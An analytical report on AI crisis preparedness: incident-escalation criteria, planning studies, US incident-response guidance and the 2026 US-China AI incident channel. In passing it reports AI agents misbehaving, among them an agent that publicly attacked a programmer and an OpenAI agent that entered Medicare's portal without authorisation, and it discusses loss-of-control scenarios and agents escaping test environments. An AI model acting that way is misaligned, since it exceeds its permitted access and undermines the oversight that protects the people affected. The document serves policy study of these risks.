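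In the 2021 exercise, players had six months' warning of an asteroid impact in central Europe. They concluded that nobody could launch a mission in time and that only evacuation would help. In April 2024, NASA gathered nearly 100 people for another exercise. Most were American officials, but some officials from abroad took part for the first time. They considered a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 14 years. It was about to pass behind the Sun for seven months, so telescopes could not be used to determine whether it would hit. Many players wanted to send a spacecraft to observe it but doubted that politicians would pay for one before the danger was certain.

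In 2022 the US National Academies recommended a test mission to show that a spacecraft could inspect a threatening asteroid at short notice. Space agencies still lacked that ability when 2024 YR4 appeared. The exercises had identified the weakness almost four years earlier, but they came with no funding to fix it.

### Ten AI incidents and eight criteria

A paper test can examine triggers more closely than an exercise with senior officials can. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented cases. The criteria form a series of gates. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the field. Some events then go directly to the highest level of escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear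 weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer's loss of control. The later gates cover patterns across incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI model for espionage | Escalated | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users made sexualised fake images of real people on a huge scale | Escalated | Severe when counted together |
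| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalated | Severe when counted together |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI | Escalated | A cross-border pattern that was hard to reverse |
| Russian-linked websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalated | A cross-border pattern that was hard to reverse |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
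| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Too mild to escalate, but a warning sign |
| Police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discarded | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discarded | Existing rules exclude military uses |
| A company allegedly failed to report a user who later attacked a school | Discarded | AI did not cause the attack |

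Gomez and colleagues then applied what they had learned to existing laws and found four design faults. The most important for a sudden danger is a trigger that requires confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in nearly every category. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but be unable to see what that person does next, so the warning interval may be over before anyone can confirm the harm.

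The researchers contrast this with the four diseases that countries must always report under the health regulations. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox in which the patient recovers and infects nobody. The researchers would allow similar treatment for AI incidents when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The comparison is sound, but doctors knew what smallpox could do before it was listed. A list meant to cover unknown techniques would have to name broad capabilities instead.

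The other faults are that laws assess incidents one at a time, set thresholds nobody can practically measure, and are written for separate events when some harms are continuous. Grouping incidents also causes a problem in the test, because the paper treats the fake images and the psychological harm as severe enough to escalate once it counts the cases together, but reports that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

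The discarded cases deserve as much attention as the escalated ones. The ricin case did not pass the first gate because nobody knew whether AI had played a part, so a rule that requires the cause to be established first can lose time, as can a rule that requires harm to have occurred. The targeting case was discarded because the framework follows existing exclusions for military work, and a plan with that exclusion could not respond to a safe first strike.

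The sample was small, and the researchers tested criteria they had written themselves. They also picked well-known incidents, so the exercise gives little evidence of how many false alarms the criteria would raise in an ordinary week.

### Preparing functions instead of scenarios

An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations suited COVID-19 badly because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) take this as a reason for governments to stop planning for the most likely crisis. They recommend that governments instead identify what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, such as shut down a computing centre or mobilise several ministries at once.

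The method has three steps. The first is to build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Scenarios within each class vary by three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. The second step is to rate each capability against each scenario on whether it would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what damage it would do. The third is to identify which capabilities rank highest under different goals, such as avoiding harmful side effects or protecting against the worst cases.

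In a pilot, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under almost every goal. The exception counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use came first with 32 per cent. If the broader pattern holds, governments could start on coordination before they agree on which danger is most likely or how much risk to accept. But in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. If each of those 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole response would succeed only 28 per cent of the time.

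The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers supplied the ratings themselves, at most two for each. They say the rankings are tentative. They belong to the same research taskforce as most of Gomez's team, so neither paper is independent support for the other. The approach is still promising for dangers that are unsafe to describe, because a government can practise closing a laboratory without knowing why it might have to.

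### The American guidance of October 2026

American agencies have begun to ask AI companies for some parts of a response plan. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, grouped under prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It recommends that companies build ways to shut agents down quickly, agree on indicators and severity scores, run drills, and notify the government.

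The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards. The actions don't have to affect anyone outside, so the definition avoids the mistake of waiting for harm. The guidance also covers near misses. NSA (2026), which announced the guidance, described such incidents more narrowly as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the announcement could decide that an agent's escape from its test environment did not count because it had done no damage outside.

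Much of the process for responding to incidents was still missing in the autumn. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but did not put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process until days later. The guidance leaves a common severity scale for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

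CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two earlier American exercises on AI security incidents. The agency used the lessons to write a playbook for sharing information, and in the second exercise it tested a draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. This is a better use of an exercise than ending with a list of recommendations, because the people who would have to follow the playbook could find faults in the draft before it was final.

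### No voters in the room

Exercises are good at exposing missing contacts and missing powers, such as when no player can say who would investigate. Such a failure is strong evidence of a gap in the plan, because the players were trying to cooperate and had nothing to lose. A success is much weaker evidence that the plan would work, because governments face pressures that players do not. Players in the March 2021 exercise generally did not endorse closing borders, although many governments facing frightened voters had done so the year before.

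The laboratory games with students had the opposite weakness, since the players could lose real money but had no ministries, laws or allies. Exercises for diplomats come somewhat closer to real conditions. The Trench's *Third tabletop exercise on emergency assistance in case of biological weapon use* describes a 2019 meeting in Geneva where more than 30 country representatives worked through an anthrax outbreak among cattle to see how a state might invoke Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to The Trench's *An anthrax attack against cattle*, two earlier exercises had clarified what a request for help would need to contain. These exercises are useful, but diplomats can accuse a fictional neighbour of an attack without damaging relations with a real one.

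Public exercises can also arouse suspicion. In the 2021 scenario, a fictional monkeypox outbreak began on 15 May 2022, and by coincidence a real one spread to several countries that month. NTI had to respond to social media posts about the match. Organisers who keep a scenario private avoid such suspicion and give attackers fewer ideas, but outsiders then cannot check whether anyone learned from the exercise.

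Unannounced drills give stronger evidence than discussion does. The IAEA regularly tests whether the national contact points for nuclear accidents answer its messages, and a panel for dangerous discoveries could time its members' replies in a similar way. The panel could also run an exercise in which one team is given a secret discovery and privately told to profit from it, and measure how long the other teams take to notice. Even this exercise would not show what a government would do with a real discovery, because a government that intended to hide one would have good reason to report promptly in a rehearsal.

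## Talks on AI after the hacking advance of 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began negotiating over AI after the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, alarmed both of them. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a reposted report from The Times, this alarm led officials to explore an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The talks are therefore a case of ad hoc cooperation. Because they are unfinished, knowledge of the outcome has not yet influenced accounts of them.

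### What was already in place

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called that meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the meeting as modest. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written after the May 2026 summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

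The Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump. One person who had urged his incoming team to keep them going told The Times that the team "didn't seem particularly interested". Unofficial contacts lasted longer. Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been discussing AI and national security for seven years.

Several jurisdictions had also written rules on reporting AI incidents, mostly for companies:

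| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 (voluntary) | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
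| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |

None of these rules requires a company to warn a foreign government. China's emergency planning also had a domestic focus. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel writes assessments for governments to discuss at the dialogue, but neither receives incident reports or can order anyone to act. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses, so neither covers any technology that would let a state strike first safely.

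### From alarm to agreement

| Date in 2026 | Step | Months since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | American officials say they want an emergency channel | About 1 |
| 19 May | China announces that the two leaders have agreed to an AI dialogue | 1.4 |
| 20 September | The United States proposes a way to notify each other of AI incidents | 5.5 |
| 25 September | The White House announces an agreement to set up a channel | 5.6 |
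| 10 November | The American treasury secretary describes the channel as planned | 7.1 |
| 19 November | The leaders meet in Shenzhen and agree on "minimum guardrails" | 7.4 |

Only six weeks after the alarm, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China and the United States had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that talks would probably begin within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. The talks took about four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported in July that officials were planning to meet in September but had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. Early in July, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, found it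 remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only "issues relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators had left export controls on AI chips out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

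On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But China's commerce ministry said that day that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Late the following night, the White House announced a channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit.

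The text on the channel is one sentence long. By contrast, governments completed two treaties in the five months after Chernobyl. They had guidelines to work from, but many more governments had to agree. By late September, a freely available Chinese model had come close to Mythos Preview on one hacking test. The ability that had alarmed the two governments was thus spreading at about the time they agreed to set up a channel.

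The leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it specifically, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying in the same sentence that this covered "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. If the agreement holds, it goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

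### One sentence about a channel

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of their agreement. The White House said they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives no further details, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a one-page Chinese statement on the whole summit as light on details.

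The U.S. and Chinese governments have not published what would trigger use of the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. A week later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, described the American proposal as still to come, which suggests the channel was at an early stage.

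In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a planned channel for rapid warnings between the US and China about serious AI incidents, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported the next day. The governments also intended to exchange good practice on testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* noted that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. No operator or deadline is public either, and the channel does not seem to have opened by early December. It could exist in secret, but it would then be of little use to the companies and agencies that must supply it with information.

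### Three months before Canberra knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

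The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and New York will give them three, but neither rule would necessarily have helped. A breach with minor effects may not count as serious. The time limits also start only when a company learns of or identifies the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report a breach months after it happens without breaking the rule. The health regulations have a similar weakness. A report made on time would still have gone to Brussels or New York State rather than Canberra.

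The Australian case matters for the US-China channel because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an American company's agent until the company notices what the agent did and tells the US government. If that takes three months, it hardly matters whether the call to Beijing takes ten minutes or two days. Australia is an American ally, so rivalry between states cannot explain the delay there, and better relations with China would not remove this kind of problem.

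### A voluntary channel and a conditional treaty

The most detailed public proposal for a channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include the theft and spread of a model's weights, and a hijacked system attacking power grids in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that are clearly the work of a state.

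The channel Elmgren and Koh propose would be voluntary, with no penalty for silence. Officials would send technical facts but would not assign blame or share intelligence, and they would exchange routine messages in quiet times to keep the line working. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run it, because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political quarrel. They accept that neither country has a good system for learning about incidents at home, but think waiting for one would take too long.

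*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025), reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing to train a model would have to accept audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The treaty is conditional because developers could continue unless the institutes found the risk unacceptable and ordered a pause.

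| Part of a plan | Channel as announced | Elmgren and Koh's proposal | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incidents, not defined | An event that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Training above a set amount of computing |
| Duty | Prompt notice, with no published deadline | None; notice is voluntary | Developers must accept audits |
| Operator | Not named | Possibly foreign ministries with technical agencies | A network of safety institutes |
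| Checking | None announced | None | Audits |
| Power to act | None | None | The institutes can order a pause |

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview would not have counted as an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because the model had gained a new ability but had not malfunctioned, and nobody had misused it. The announcement would therefore not have triggered the channel they recommend, even though it caused the alarm that led to the talks. Their channel is for accidents and crimes, so it may not cover a technological vulnerability that first appears as a successful experiment.

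The treaty's trigger handles new abilities better, because auditors would examine a large model before anyone knew what it could do. Governments could also publish the computing threshold safely, because it contains no information about how to cause harm. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss more of the dangerous models every year. The treaty would also require each power to accept an outside body's authority over its leading companies, and neither has offered to do so.

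Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries begin with agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. The two governments have started with the alerts, which are much easier to agree on than verification because neither side has to let inspectors in.

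### Habit and substance

Supporters of a modest channel think its main benefit is practice. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

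None of this requires friendly relations between the governments. A participant in the unofficial talks told Brookings (2026) that the context was one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The clearest shared interest is avoiding a war over an accident. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, warns that either side could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Quickly telling the other side that a system has malfunctioned might prevent that mistake, even if the other side doesn't fully believe it.

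Sceptics can point to the record of earlier hotlines. Elmgren and Koh report that calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan. A separate defence line, which requires 48 hours' notice for a call, went unused when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. China also cancelled other military talks after the Taiwan visit to show its displeasure. Communication failed when the two sides most needed to talk, and a habit formed in quiet months might lapse in the same way.

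The channel also leaves the governments to negotiate almost everything after a call. A Chinese official who learned that a dangerous American model had escaped would have no agreed right to details and no promise that anyone would shut the model down. Samm Sacks, an expert at the think tank New America, told ThePrint before the talks that the results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations would be an important starting point. That seems fair, since the channel would be cheap and could stop one kind of disaster. It would be a mistake only if the governments treated it as a substitute for deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

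### Who could act on a message

Even an answered call is useless if the person who takes it can neither understand the message nor act on it. Asia Society's briefing calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power, while the powerful agencies lack that knowledge. The briefing concludes that, with this gap in place, approval from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

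The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has most of the American government's relevant expertise. It tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before release. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have both sought a leading role in these reviews. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has few staff for AI and little experience with it.

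China has a similar difficulty. Its foreign ministry can negotiate, but it has no technical staff to evaluate AI models and cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the army. China presents a network of universities and laboratories as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Some members test models, but the network itself does not.

Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical agencies: the State Department with CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the internet regulator. They take the idea from the American centre that exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons, which is led by a diplomat with a military officer as deputy. The actual negotiations have gone through Bessent and He, who also handle trade. They can raise the subject with both leaders, but this arrangement leaves open who would be on duty overnight.

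Asia Society expects useful arrangements to take at least one or two years to build. This is an outside forecast, but the health regulations took even longer to put into practice. In the first section's terms, the two governments may have finished the easiest part of *N* and barely begun *S*.

### What an incident report gives away

A government that reports an accident also reveals something about its technology. If an American AI agent breaks into a well-defended network, the report shows what American models can do. If the agent used an unpatched software flaw, describing the flaw could let China's intelligence service exploit it. The American government is keeping its test for dangerous hacking ability classified, partly because a published threshold could reveal how its own cyber operations work.

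Washington also worries about theft. Chinese researchers say nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that American officials can easily take this as a request for secrets. Beijing sees American AI companies working ever more closely with the security agencies, so it may suspect that anything it tells an American safety body will reach the intelligence services. A Chinese report that a model had escaped control would also expose a weakness in an industry that Beijing presents to other countries as responsible.

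A worked example shows when these fears would keep a government silent. An American agent breaks into a Chinese power company by mistake. If China traces the break-in without any warning from Washington, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will treat the break-in as an attack, which would mean a loss of 100 for the United States. A report reduces that chance to 5 per cent but gives away secrets worth 10. The expected loss is therefore 15 from reporting and 30*q* from silence, where *q* is the chance that China traces the break-in, so the United States should report if *q* is above 50 per cent. If the two sides had agreed on a short form that gave away secrets worth only 1, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

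The numbers are invented, but they support Elmgren and Koh's advice to keep messages narrow. They also suggest that a government has good reason to report an accident in its rival's territory, because the rival will probably notice it. The same government would stay quiet about a dangerous technique that exists only in one laboratory, because *q* is near zero.

### Eight months in

By early December 2026, eight months after the alarm, the two governments had agreed on a telephone line, the lightest kind of arrangement, but apparently had not yet put it into operation. *N* + *S* is therefore more than eight months in this case. A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups, which Bessent mentioned in May, would have addressed the danger more directly, but the governments do not seem to have announced one.

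The starting date is open to dispute, as in the historical cases. Both governments had recognised the need for talks on AI risks by November 2023, almost three years before a channel was announced. Mythos Preview may also have contributed less than officials said. By September, AI agents had broken into several outside systems, and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention to the risk of extinction. Most of this happened after the May discussions but before the September agreement.

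Conditions in 2026 were unusually good for diplomacy. Trump and Xi had met three times by November and planned a fourth meeting for December, so officials repeatedly had a date to work towards. Bessent and He were already negotiating over tariffs. The leaders still discussed AI in Shenzhen even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days earlier. In a year without summits, the same alarm might have led to nothing by December.

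On the other hand, the alarm was fairly mild, since Mythos Preview had caused no disaster and Anthropic controlled who could use it. If an AI system shut down hospitals in both countries, the governments might move faster, or they might blame each other and stop talking, as they did after the collision near Hainan. One case is not enough to show which is more likely, and this one has not yet involved a real emergency.

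The next year should provide better evidence. A published definition of an incident, or a test call that both sides answer within the hour, would show that *S* is nearly complete. If one government reported something embarrassing that the other had not discovered, that would mean much more, though the public might not hear of it for years.
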